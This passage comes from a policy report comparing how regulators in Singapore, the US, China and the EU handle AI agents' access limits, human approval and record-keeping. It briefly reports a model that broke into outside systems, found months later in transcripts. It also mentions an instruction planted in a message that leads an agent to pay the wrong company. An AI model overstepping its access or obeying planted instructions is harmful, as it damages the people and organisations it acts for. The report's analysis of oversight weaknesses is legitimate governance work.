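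4. tell users what the agent can do and train them to use it

The first part is close to least privilege, and the third includes an allowlist. Following the framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company that ignores the framework may find that choice harder to defend if its agent then causes damage.

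The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards but can't order private companies to follow them. In January 2026 its centre for AI standards asked the public how to secure AI agents, including how to limit and monitor what an agent can reach. In a February concept paper on agents' identity and authority, another part of NIST asked how an agent could prove that it is allowed to take a particular action, how to record that a person had delegated authority to it, and how to limit it to the access it needs ("least privilege") when nobody can fully predict what that will be. NIST also launched a programme that month to develop standards for agents.

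These were questions, which fairly reflects the state of the field, because researchers who have tried to compute permissions for each task still get many of them wrong. NIST's work could still become influential if it leads shops and banks to adopt a common way for agents to identify themselves.

### China and OpenClaw

OpenClaw spread quickly in China in early 2026. In February the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that badly configured installations exposed their owners to attacks and data leaks. In March, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had told government agencies and state-run companies, including the largest banks, not to install it on office computers. The authorities didn't publish those notices, so their exact scope is unclear.

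The ministry's security platform advised everyone else not to run OpenClaw from an administrator's account, to give it only the permissions a task needs, and to require a second confirmation or a person's approval before it deletes files, sends data or changes system settings. It also advised them to keep OpenClaw's control panel off the public internet, which would have prevented the exposure Jamieson O'Reilly found.

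Chinese policy both restricted and encouraged agents. While central authorities were restricting OpenClaw in state offices, the Longgang district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies for people who built products with it. These policies are consistent, because a leak from a state bank's office computer could harm millions of customers who never chose to use an agent. By June, China's cyberspace regulator had also issued rules for agents in general, according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026).

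### When regulators oblige others to permit access

The strongest evidence that regulators grant access comes from competition and payment law. European payment rules already require banks to give licensed services access, although lawmakers wrote them with budgeting and payment apps in mind.

Competition authorities have begun to address rival AI services' access to large platforms. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. The order did not give AI agents the right to read people's messages. In January 2026 the European Commission started to specify how Google must let rival AI services use the Android features that its own Gemini uses. This access could matter more than access to WhatsApp, since an assistant that can control other apps may reach much of what is on a phone.

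Italy's two actions, taken less than three years apart, are consistent because one authority was protecting personal data and the other was protecting competition. Both could act against the same assistant on the same day. Similarly, a rule that forces a phone maker to admit rival agents still leaves those agents subject to the GDPR. The overall change is better described as different authorities widening and narrowing different kinds of access, often at the same time, than as a move from "no" to "yes".

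### Limits, approval and records

The official texts differ in legal force, but they all call for organisations to limit what an agent can reach, keep people in control, and keep records.

| | Limits on access | Human approval | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Only the data each purpose needs | A real human role in some serious decisions | Evidence that the organisation follows the rules |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No specific rule on permissions | People must be able to override and stop the system | Automatic logs |
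| AI Act, most powerful models | The developer chooses safeguards | No general rule | Reports of serious incidents |
| Singapore's framework | Limits on tools, data and autonomy | At important points | Monitoring of agents in use |
| NIST's concept paper | Asks how to apply least privilege | Asks how to link approvals to an agent's identity | Asks how to trace actions to a person |
| China's advice on OpenClaw | Only the permissions a task needs | Before deleting, sending or changing settings | Activity logs |

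Human approval is the weakest of the three. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Article 14 of the AI Act in effect requires reminding people that they may rely too much on a computer, but a reminder is unlikely to restore their attention on the fiftieth prompt. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also criticises the Act for dividing responsibility for this bias unevenly between the companies that make a system and those that use it.

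The number of reviewers matters less than how carefully each one checks. If two reviewers were each as inattentive as the testers and their misses were independent, they would together stop only about 25% of dangerous commands (1 − 0.864²), and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones. This doesn't show that the AI Act's two-person rule fails, because checking a face match is a different task from reading a command.

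IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complains that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea". The texts mostly don't require the kind of approval that worked worst in the study, though. Article 14 is about people being able to watch and intervene, and Singapore and China reserve approval for important actions. People should pay more attention when they get fewer prompts. But people in Yan's experiment still approved many of the suspicious actions that a reviewer referred to them, so even rare prompts have to explain the action clearly.

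Requiring a person to approve an action could make agents less safe if companies used that person to replace an automatic reviewer that catches more. Regulators could avoid this by judging results, requiring companies to periodically insert harmless imitations of dangerous actions into their approval process and report how many their staff or software caught. Singapore's framework already advises companies to audit whether their human oversight works.

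Limits on access are the best supported of the three safeguards because they don't depend on anyone paying attention. Yet the AI Act has an article on human oversight and no equivalent one requiring limits on access. Records don't depend on attention either, but they help only after the event. Because Anthropic still had the transcripts, it discovered in August that a model had broken into outside systems in January.

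Detailed records also conflict with data-protection law. A complete log of an agent that reads someone's mailbox contains a copy of much of that mailbox, including messages from friends. A company can reduce the problem by recording which message the agent opened and what it did next, but not the message's text. That is usually enough to establish that the agent paid the wrong company, but it may not be enough to find the instruction planted in a message that caused the payment.
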